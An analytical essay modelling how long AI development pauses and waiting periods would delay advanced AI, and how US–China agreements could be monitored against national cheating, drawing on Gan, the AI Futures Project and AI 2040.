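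The risk of collapse matters little for a pause this short. At a hazard of 0.2 a year, a six-week pause loses about half a day of expected held time, and even at 2 a year it loses only four or five days. Almost all of the difference between the six weeks held and the three days of delay gained comes from the work that continues during the pause.

Amodei nonetheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that standard, Anthropic is giving up a good part of its lead. If the AI Futures Project is right, though, Anthropic will regain most of that lead because the later run will be better. The two-to-three-day estimate covers only the late start, and the transfer of staff could set Anthropic back more.

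### What a waiting period delays

A 14-day wait is a third as long as the postponement, but its modelled delay is about ten times as large if it applies throughout *takeoff*, the period in which AI increasingly drives its own improvement. The next table gives estimates for this wait and longer ones. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The others come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

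| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best human AI researchers | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, from a 60–90-day wait | Lifland |
| AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months, from a 60–90-day wait | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, from a 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of estimates agree well, but the agreement is not independent evidence because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model. Their delays are a little longer, probably because their milestone, superintelligence, comes later, after more waiting periods. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

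During a wait, research continues with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind. Each wait therefore delays progress by less than its own length, and the total delay exceeds the length of one wait only because the waits repeat.

Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast, and at the new speed the next model takes 60 days to build. With a 14-day wait, researchers spend the first 14 days using the old model and do only as much work as the new one would allow in seven, so the next model takes 67 days instead of 60. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. If the wait for each generation adds seven days, the total delay is 42 days, three times the length of one wait.

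A wait of w days delays research by w × (1 − 1/r) days if the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one. With smaller improvements, each wait causes less delay, but more waits are needed to reach the same total speed-up. As the improvements get very small, the total delay approaches w × ln(R) days, where R is the speed-up over the whole takeoff. If AI made research ten times as fast overall, 14-day waits would add about 32 days.

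Longer waits have diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. One likely reason is that models arrive so quickly late in takeoff that researchers would finish the next one before a long wait ended, even with only the old model's help.

Amodei argued earlier in the autumn that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it "bought us even an extra year or two". At 2.1 days of delay per day of wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer because of diminishing returns. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants them longer than 90 days. The AI Futures Project has also suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to work on AI research.

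These estimates assume that the 60–90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, the wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Under annawang's proposal, a developer files a fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, which starts the waiting period. The rule covers a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to *complete* its wait, so a series of small steps would eventually trigger it.

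Unlike a single six-week delay, a repeated wait adds delay only while the rule remains in force. If takeoff takes 18 months and the hazard of abandoning the rule is 0.2 a year, the rule has a 74% chance of lasting until the end of takeoff. The expected delay from a 14-day wait then falls from 28 days to between 21 and 24, depending on how much of the delay comes late in takeoff. If only one company waits, a rival may reach the milestone first.

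### How growing computing power shortens a full pause

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has a simple model of how developers catch up after a pause that stops capability research completely.

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes T = 18 months, a figure that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Capability grows at the rate

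dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total computing power and x is the share that goes to capability research. The function φ(F) measures how much researchers' own models help them. In the scenario, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. The exponent ε is ½, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed of research.

Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario. Research capacity, which is (xK)^ε, therefore doubles every twelve months. If it starts at 1, it is e^(gt) after t months, where the monthly growth rate g is ln(2)/12, or about 0.058.

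To find the effect of a pause, divide both sides of the equation by φ(F). The left side then depends only on how much capability the lab still has to gain, and the right side only on research capacity. Reaching the final milestone therefore takes a fixed total of capacity, added up over time, whenever the work is done. At full speed the total is

(e^(gT) − 1) / g

which comes to 31.7 months of work at the starting capacity. If the lab stops for the first d months and finishes D months late, it works from month d to month T + D, and the total is

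(e^(g(T + D)) − e^(gd)) / g

The two totals have to be equal. Solving for D gives the delay to the final milestone:

D(d) = (1/g) × ln(e^(gT) + e^(gd) − 1) − T

For a 12-month pause, the formula above gives a delay of 5.24 months. Gan's appendix, which has the same formula in a slightly different form, gives 5.2. In the lost year, the lab would have done work that takes 17.3 months at its starting capacity. From month 18, when it would otherwise have finished, its capacity is at least 2.8 times the starting level and still growing, so it makes up the lost work in just over five months.

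The next table applies the formula to longer pauses.

| Length of pause | Delay to the final milestone | Delay as a share of the pause | Length of takeoff after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 44% | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 52% | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 months | 60% | 3.6 months |
| 60 months | 43.0 months | 72% | 1.0 month |

The first month of a pause delays the final milestone by only 11 days, and the sixtieth by 29. Each extra month adds chips that speed up the takeoff after the pause. Early in a pause, that takeoff would still last many months, so more chips can shorten it considerably, but after five years it would be so short that they hardly could. The added chips can never save more than the 18 months the takeoff would have lasted without a pause, so for a very long pause the delay approaches the length of the pause minus 18 months.

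Even a complete six-week halt at the start of takeoff would delay its end by only 15 days in this model. That is still several times the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's postponement. The two figures come from different models, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much it matters whether other research stops too.

The delay also depends on the milestone. A lab that pauses for a year at the start reaches the first new level of capability a year late, the halfway point about six months late, and the end of takeoff 5.2 months late. The pause therefore delays early risks, such as a moderately capable model helping someone design a weapon, by more than it delays risks from the final stage.

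### A faster takeoff after the pause

The last column of the table may matter as much as the delay. After a five-year pause, a lab would have about a thousand times as much computing power and would make in a month the progress that would otherwise have taken a year and a half. That would leave regulators and safety researchers very little time to react to anything that only shows up in the more capable models. The AI Futures Project has warned that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

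Gan finds that a faster takeoff can also help. Some of the danger comes from having a risky model in the world, and it builds up with every month at that level of capability. A lab that catches up quickly spends fewer months at each level. In the scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, a year's pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research makes no progress. But a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because it leaves a more dangerous model in use for an extra year.

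That result assumes that the danger of each step forward doesn't depend on how fast the lab takes it. If rushing makes each step much more dangerous, catching up could add risk.

that it does, because a lab in a hurry has less time to test each model before it builds the next.

Regulators could prevent the catch-up by limiting how much computing power the lab uses for capability research after the pause. If the lab used just enough to retrace its old path, every milestone would arrive late by the full length of the pause. That would be an eighth of its computing power after a one-year pause, as noted earlier, but only about one part in two thousand after a five-year pause. A limit that tight would in practice be a second agreement, with its own risk of collapse.

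### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The formula's main assumption is that chip building continues at its usual pace during the pause. If computing power stopped growing too, the lab would restart where it left off, and a one-year pause would delay every milestone by a year. If the pause halved the growth rate of computing power until research restarted, a one-year pause would delay the final milestone by 8.4 months instead of 5.2, and a five-year pause would delay it by 47 months instead of 43.

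Halving the growth rate is plausible, because companies buy many of their chips to train new models. But they also need chips to serve customers, and an agreement could leave that use unrestricted. Whether the agreement covers chip production could affect the delay from a short pause more than anything negotiators do about the pause's length, though it makes much less difference to the delay from a five-year pause.

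A longer takeoff also reduces the delay from a pause, because there is more time to catch up. With a 36-month takeoff, which Gan treats as a slow case, a one-year pause delays the end by only two months, and a five-year pause delays it by 27 months.

A pause that starts partway through takeoff causes a longer delay, because less work remains for the extra chips to speed up. Starting the one-year pause at month 12 instead of month 0 increases the delay from 5.2 months to 9.3. But the lab would have more capable and more dangerous models in use while it waited.

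Gan's inputs are judgements, mostly from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how research speed responds to computing power during a takeoff. Computing power also could not keep doubling every six months indefinitely. The table's five-year row requires it to grow a thousand-fold, which would strain the supply of electricity and money long before the five years were over.

The same equations can be used to check the waiting-period estimates. For very short waits, they imply about 1.8 days of delay to the final milestone per day of wait, close to the AI Futures Project's figure of two. If computing power weren't growing, they would imply 2.3 days, the natural logarithm of the tenfold speed-up. Returns also diminish much more strongly at long waits. In Gan's scenario, a rule that researchers may use only models at least 21 months old causes only 12 months of delay.

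### Expected delay when the pause may collapse

To turn expected held time into expected delay, multiply each day's chance of survival by the delay that the day adds. A day at age t adds D′(t), the slope of the delay formula, so

expected effective delay = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) × D′(t) dt

with

D′(t) = e^(gt) / (e^(gT) + e^(gt) − 1)

This assumes that developers go back to work at full speed after a collapse, with all the chips they have built up, just as they would after a planned end. The next table uses a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, which is again only an example, and Gan's 18-month takeoff. All figures are in months.

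| Nominal length | Delay if the pause runs its full length | Expected held time | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.2 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 years | 12.5 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 years | 21.6 | 27.1 | 15.6 |
| 5 years | 43.0 | 37.9 | 25.2 |
| 10 years | 102.0 | 51.9 | 38.9 |
| 20 years | 222.0 | 58.9 | 45.9 |
| No end date | – | 60.0 | 47.0 |

A five-year pause therefore holds for about 38 months on average and delays the final milestone by about 25 months. Of the 35-month difference between the planned pause and the delay, 22 months are due to collapse and 13 to catching up.

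Putting the average held time of 38 months into the delay formula gives 23 months, which is slightly below the true average delay. Long pauses delay AI by a larger share of their length than short ones do, so the pauses that last all five years raise the average delay by more than the ones that collapse early lower it.

In the basic model, each extra year of pause adds less expected delay than the year before. With catching up included, the yearly gain rises through the third year and then falls. The first year adds 4.7 months of expected delay, the second 5.4, the third 5.5 and the fourth 5.1. An extra month adds the most expected delay at about month 26. Until then, the rising share of each month that remains as delay outweighs the falling chance that the pause is still in force.

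This strengthens the case for asking for a pause of two or three years instead of one year, but adds little to the case for twenty. After about five years, nearly every extra month the pause holds adds a month of delay, so the earlier results for long pauses apply almost unchanged.

A pause whose hazard starts high and then falls often collapses early, so it causes little delay. Under the basic model's three survival curves, a pause with a five-year ceiling gives an expected delay of 32 months if the hazard rises as the pause ages, 25 months if it is constant and 16 months if it falls.

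### A pause that slows research without stopping it

Real rules will probably let some research through. Suppose an international agency enforces strict limits for two years, but AI progress continues at a fifth of its normal speed. Developers still make 0.4 years' worth of normal progress, so the pause delays them by 1.6 years. In general, a pause of length L with progress at a fraction q of normal speed delays progress by L × (1 − q), provided that normal speed resumes afterwards. With a hazard of 0.2 a year, the expected delay from the two-year pause falls to 1.3 years.

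That calculation leaves out the extra chips. In Gan's model, a two-year pause at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by 12.5 months if research stops completely, and by 10.6 months if research capacity runs at a fifth of its normal level. The continued research therefore shortens the delay by only about two months.

Over a five-year pause, this leak reduces the delay far more. Research at a fifth of normal capacity still speeds up as chips accumulate and models improve, and in this model it reaches the final milestone after 40 months, while the pause is still formally in force. The delay is 22 months, about half of the 43 that a complete halt would give. With this leak, extending the pause beyond 40 months would not delay that milestone any further, even if the pause had no risk of collapse.

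Research at that speed also needs little computing power. In the model, research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so a fifth of normal speed needs only 4% of the usual research chips. At a twentieth of normal speed, which needs 0.25% of them, research would reach the milestone in 63 months, and no pause that lets research continue at that speed could delay the milestone by more than 45 months.

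## A US–China pause: how a rival's catch-up time limits how long it holds

The delay calculations so far treat the developers as a single group that stops and restarts together. If the United States paused and China did not, the pause could last only as long as Americans were willing to let their lead shrink. If both paused, each would worry that the other had secretly restarted. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models both cases. The model's two countries are a generic leader and follower, but the size of the lead comes from estimates for the United States and China.

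### When only the leader pauses

Let G be the capability gap between the two countries. After the leader halts, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. The follower also copies, for example by training its models on the output of the leader's models or by using methods that the leader discovered. Copying closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. The gap therefore changes at the rate

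dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ at the moment of the halt, it reaches zero after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from original research when the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from copying.

Before the halt, the follower kept pace with the leader at a speed of a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Gan calls this lag the raw lead. With a raw lead of six months and u at about 3.9, δ is about 13% a month and the catch-up time is 12 months. Catching up takes twice as long as the raw lead because the follower has less and less left to copy. After six months it has closed 69% of the gap and is moving at under half its original speed. Near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research and moves at a fifth of its original speed.

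The 12 months is an assumption in Gan's model. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the raw American lead at four to eight months and gives a guess of about a year for China to catch up if the United States halted. Under the formula, that guess implies that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the true share. If copying supplied only half of the follower's progress, a six-month lead would last 8.3 months.

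Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If copying supplies 80% of Chinese progress, China would take eight months to close a four-month gap and 28 months to close a 14-month one.

A leader that pauses alone does not stay ahead any longer by announcing a pause longer than its rival's catch-up time. Bostrom calls such a pause "self-limiting" because it expires when a competitor catches up. Suppose the catch-up time is 12 months, the leader restarts rather than be overtaken, and the hazard of the pause ending for other reasons is 0.2 a year. Pauses announced for one year and for ten years would then both last 10.9 months on average. Bostrom notes that the competitor might also agree to halt if the case for caution were strong enough, which would extend the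 pause.

The leader can lengthen the follower's catch-up time by making its models harder to copy. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead raises it to 13.5 months.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead much longer, since it only has to match the follower's research. In Gan's calibration, that takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power, compared with the usual 50%. The leader could then stretch its takeoff from 18 months to about 47 without losing the lead. But the chance of a global catastrophe would fall only from 80% to 72%, because the follower would be building dangerous AI in the meantime.

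### When both countries pause

A mutual pause freezes the capability gap, so neither country loses ground by complying, and both can continue safety research. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36 months. These figures hold only if the first country to complete its takeoff can also end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance is still 79% with a 24-month pause.

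Either country might restart in secret. If the follower does, the leader has until the follower catches up to detect it and respond. That catch-up time shrinks during a pause, even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips.

| Month in which the follower secretly restarts | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

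Research capacity doubles every year in this model, so the follower's own research would go twice as fast after a one-year pause and four times as fast after a two-year pause, but copying would go no faster. In the simple formula, doubling a gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months and quadrupling it gives 5.1 months, close to the full model's results.

The inspectors therefore have to expose cheating faster the longer the pause lasts. A system that exposes cheating within ten months would stop a follower that restarted on the first day from drawing level undetected, but would be more than a month too late if the follower restarted a year into the pause. The two countries' AI models would not have changed during that year, so an official who watched only the capability gap would miss the growing danger.

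### How much monitoring an agreement needs

To find out when this makes an agreement unworkable, Gan gives each country a payoff for each of the four combinations of pausing and advancing. A country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4. It gets half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

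| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing no matter what the other does. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the method, and no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control.

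Monitoring changes the calculation because a country that cheats may get caught in time. The other country then restarts, which it prefers because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at a constant rate of m per month, and that the response window is w months. The chance that the programme escapes discovery is e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay if

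3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would catch only 32% of cheats in time. Such weak monitoring is enough because a mutual pause is worth nearly as much as a successful breakout and far more than a race.

A government might reasonably refuse to rely on an agreement if 68% of cheats would go undetected. Cutting that share to 10% would require 0.19 discoveries a month at the start of the pause, six times the rate that leaves 68% undetected.

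A monitored pause must also leave each country better off than a race. Each gains 1.5 by moving from a race to a mutual pause, but monitoring that makes m discoveries a month reduces that gain by 27 × m. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. That is enough to deter cheating at first, but far less than a 90% detection rate would require.

Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the response window, here the follower's catch-up time, is shorter than that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, so a 36-month pause stops being workable a little over halfway through. At month 24, each country's payoff with adequate monitoring would be 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing.

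Gan calls month 18.9 a boundary for the chosen inputs, "not an estimated treaty lifetime". The pause could fail earlier because racing remains an equilibrium throughout, meaning that a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

### What a breakout would win

The calculation assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader, but Gan's simulation gives a reason to doubt this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it after a year. The leader then restarts with a large stock of chips and still completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed.

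Breaking out therefore makes sense for this follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The lead would last at least two years. Gan's equations imply that by month 36 the follower would be about a fifth of the way through the takeoff, progress that would have taken the leader ten months at full speed. A government might use such a lead for cyberattacks or new weapons. If the follower cared only about finishing first, it would have no reason to cheat, and the shrinking window would not threaten the agreement.

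The leader can cheat too. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but a secret programme in the leading country would also speed up as computing power grows. If 12 months of progress at the initial full speed would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation stops being workable at month 12.4.

### How far the date moves

The next table shows how the last workable month changes with the inputs. Except in the final row, the two countries have agreed to pause for 36 months.

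| Change to the inputs | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed instead of 13% | 8.0 |
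| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| The follower copies nothing and keeps pace through its own research | Never workable |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months and the pause 72 | 19.1 |

With cheaper monitoring, the pause is safe after month 31.8 because the scheduled restart is then too close for a country that cheats to catch up first. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time even on the first day.

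In the last two rows, doubling the planned length of the pause from three years to six leaves the last workable month unchanged, because the follower's catch-up time depends on how long the pause has lasted, not on its planned length. With these inputs, the five-year pause in Plan A would need cheaper monitoring or some other improvement to last the full five years.

Matching safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises the payoff from a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and it shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. If inspectors also have to check the safety research, the extra months remain as long as this raises the cost of monitoring by less than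 27%.

The results for closer rivals are less encouraging. The follower in the main example can do only as much original research as the leader could with 1.7% of its own computing power, which may understate what Chinese developers could do without American models to copy. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. No long agreement with such a rival is workable at the baseline monitoring cost, although one could start at half that cost.

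Gan also replaces the game's invented risks with those of the takeoff scenario, in which an unrestrained takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and therefore cannot deter it. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to respond believable. Cooperation works only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth much less, and cooperation fails almost at once. The direction of the effect is much more reliable than any of the dates.

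### Hidden chips and better algorithms

In Gan's model, the hazard of collapse rises only because of chips, since compliant countries stop all research into more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that capability comes from both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one lets capability grow through the other. If algorithms also improved during the pause, the hazard would probably rise faster than in Gan's model.

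Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who warned of an endless pause.) Suppose a country hides a cluster of chips with a hundredth of the computing power that a dangerous model needs today. The cluster would be powerful enough for such a model after a little over four years at the slow end of the range, or less than 14 months at the fast end.

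Peter Barnett therefore thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would require limits on research as well as on chips. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if a country recruited them for a secret programme. Monitoring researchers would work far less well once AI could do the research itself, and Gan's pause begins when AI can already automate software engineering.

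Chips may be easier to control because a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. If inspectors ensured that new chips went only to monitored data centres, a secret programme would have to rely on chips its government had already hidden, and its research would no longer speed up as the pause went on. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would then stop shrinking and stay at about 12 months or more. However, governments that saw an agreement coming might stockpile chips, and Barnett expects existing chips to be much harder to track than new ones.

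Barnett also thinks governments could reverse some setbacks, such as a refusal to allow inspections or the growing influence of AI companies, but could hardly undo the discovery of a better algorithm. If this is right, governments can slow the growth of the technological part of the hazard but not easily reduce it, while the political part could rise or fall. Barnett gives no hazard rates, and thinks nobody can predict when restraint will become impossible.

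### From a date to a survival curve

In Gan's baseline, cooperation stops being workable at month 18.9. If a 36-month pause collapses at that point and nothing else can end it, the probability that it is still in force, S(t), stays at 1 until then and drops to zero. Under a constant hazard, S(t) would fall gradually from the start. If the pause also faces a hazard of 0.2 a year from other causes, it lasts 16.2 months on average, compared with 27.1 months if cooperation stayed workable throughout.

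The cliff is sharp only because the calculation treats every input as known. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring could cost anywhere from half to about 1.7 times Gan's figure, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The upper limit is the highest cost at which a long pause could start. Each possible cost gives its own collapse date, so the chance that the pause is still in force declines gradually. Ignoring other causes of collapse, a 36-month pause would have an 87% chance of still being in force after six months, 73% after a year, 58% after 18 months and 41% after two years. It would have about a 16% chance of lasting the full 36 months.

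The hazard on this curve rises from about 0.27 a year in the first six months to about 1.2 a year between months 24 and 30. Over the first two years it resembles a Weibull curve with k of about 1.5. The hazard rises because every pause becomes more likely to end as it ages. This outweighs the effect seen earlier with an uncertain but constant hazard, where the overall hazard fell over time because the fragile pauses ended first.

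Uncertainty about the other inputs would spread the collapse dates further. A pause might collapse in its first months if the follower turned out to be strong on its own, or never face the problem if inspectors could keep new chips out of secret programmes.

### Why a shorter pause might last longer

Gan's model also suggests that a pause with an earlier scheduled restart might last longer than one with a later restart, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. A cheat needs enough time to catch up before the restart. If the restart comes first, the leader resumes work while still ahead.

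In the baseline, cooperation becomes unworkable at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. A follower that restarted then would catch up at month 25.8. One that restarted later would catch up later, because the catch-up time falls by less than a month for each month that passes. If the pause ends by month 25.8, a breakout that monitoring fails to deter would not have time to succeed. A 25-month pause would therefore last its full term, while a 36-month pause would collapse after 19 months.

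A later end date gives a country that cheats more time, so the pause is less likely to still be holding at any given point. The basic formula for expected held time does not account for this effect.

The next table applies this reasoning to Gan's baseline and to the uncertain monitoring cost, again ignoring other causes of collapse. The second and third columns are in months.

| Nominal length | Held time with Gan's inputs | Expected held time with uncertain monitoring cost | Chance of reaching the end date with uncertain monitoring cost |
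|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 100% |
| 18 months | 18.0 | 15.5 | 82% |
| 24 months | 24.0 | 18.1 | 62% |
| 30 months | 18.9 | 19.7 | 40% |
| 36 months | 18.9 | 20.3 | 16% |
| No end date | 18.9 | 20.0 | – |

With known inputs, a pause holds for five fewer months if the parties ask for 30 months instead of 24. When the monitoring cost is uncertain, the expected time it holds levels off at around 20 months instead of dropping. Asking for more than 30 months has almost no effect either way.

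The end date still matters a lot to a safety programme that needs a fixed amount of time. If the programme takes two years, a 24-month pause has a 62% chance of lasting long enough, compared with 41% for a 36-month pause. The shorter pause also gives up fairly little safety in Gan's scenario, where most of the reduction in risk comes in the first two years. Choosing the shorter pause doesn't help if the safety work takes five years.

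Gan warns that the game's payoffs don't apply to a breakout interrupted by the scheduled restart, so they can't be used to calculate what a cheat would gain from one. In a 26-month pause, a follower that restarted at month 22 could not overtake the leader, but Gan's equations imply that it would close about two-thirds of the gap by the end. A government might think that worth the risk of getting caught. If so, the longest safe pause is shorter than 26 months, although it is hard to say by how much.

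Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expect a pause to end on a known date can spend the final months preparing to speed up. However, both sides can easily verify that the date has arrived, which is not true of a condition such as "when AI is safe".

A right to withdraw openly might reduce the pressure to cheat. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken so far. If both countries stayed paused during the notice period and then restarted together, the leader would keep its lead. A follower that wanted to overtake would still have to act in secret, but one that had only lost faith in the agreement would have a safer way to leave.

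A short pause may be the only kind available to countries that are nearly level in AI. A country with no lead cannot pause alone, and Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. In Gan's model, a rival with equal computing power that is six months behind needs 4.4 months to catch up, so it could not overtake the leader during a four-month pause, even without inspections. If the two countries were exactly level, any secret progress would immediately put whichever country cheated ahead, and the pause would be safe only if a small lead had little value.

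The protection from an early end date depends on both sides believing it. Gan's game covers one review at a time and doesn't model repeated renewals. Gan notes that renewal could help, because countries have more reason to cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other. But if the follower expects a 24-month pause to be extended to 36, it can plan a breakout as though the pause were 36 months long from the start. A government that wanted three years could sign for two and hope to extend, but the more confidently its rival expected the extension, the less the two-year end date would protect the pause.

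## AI 2040: choosing between an early open-ended halt and a later five-year pause

Governments that want a pause have to decide when to start it and how long to ask for. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but does not predict that Plan A will happen. An alternative it considers, Plan S (for "shutdown"), would immediately stop AI from becoming more capable.

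Plan A begins with a US–China deal in 2029 and a halt of about six months while inspectors set up their equipment. Developers then build more capable systems at a controlled pace and publish their research, until the five-year pause begins around 2035. During that pause, AI at the level of top human experts works on making its successors safe. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo describes both pauses as temporary. The target for restarting is 2040, but the second pause can continue indefinitely if the safety problems remain unsolved.

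Plan S has no restart date. According to AI 2040, its best versions treat the halt as temporary and use several years of it to plan a careful restart.

### How long the authors expect a deal to last

AI 2040's main objection to Plan S is that even a well-run version "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The paper argues that treaties end, and it would rather the race to superintelligence resumed early under good conditions than later in the middle of a crisis.

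Their example is START, which lasted about thirty years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds the nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". If Russia's suspension of New START and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal both count as collapses, there were two in about 29 years, or 0.069 a year. With only two cases, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.008 to 0.25.

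The AI 2040 team is not much more confident about Plan A. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the team sees about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. In a comment under Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team puts the chance of this by 2040 at about 50%. If the hazard is constant, these figures imply rates of 0.065 and 0.063 a year, which cover serious impairment as well as collapse.

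If "a decade or so" means an even chance of collapse within ten years, the hazard for Plan S is 0.069 a year, almost the same as for Plan A. Kokotajlo guesses that Plan A would be more stable, but on these numbers the difference is small, so the case for Plan A has to rest mostly on something other than stability.

The authors also doubt that governments will adopt Plan A. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance, while 80,000 Hours reports 5–20% for Plan A or something like it.

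### What a ten-year median implies

"Plausibly" could mean a one-in-four chance of collapse within a decade or a four-in-five chance. The next table gives the expected held time, in years, for both readings and for an even chance, assuming a constant hazard.

| Chance of collapse within ten years | Hazard per year | 5-year pause | 20-year pause | 40-year pause | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
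| 25% | 0.029 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
| 50% | 0.069 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| 80% | 0.161 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

If a pause has an even chance of collapsing within ten years, a twenty-year pause is expected to last 6.6 years longer than a five-year one. Extending the plan from twenty years to forty adds another 2.7 years. Each extra year planned adds at least a tenth of a year to the expected duration until the planned pause reaches 33 years. Even if AI 2040 is right that Plan S would collapse within about a decade, it would still make sense to ask for twenty years instead of five.

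The ceiling of 14.4 years may be too low if the hazard is uncertain. A 75% chance that the hazard is 0.1 and a 25% chance that it is 0.01 also give even odds of lasting ten years, but they raise the ceiling to 32.5 years. Going from twenty years to forty then adds 4.6 years instead of 2.7. Kokotajlo says evidence that such deals can last for decades would be a strong argument for something much closer to Plan S.

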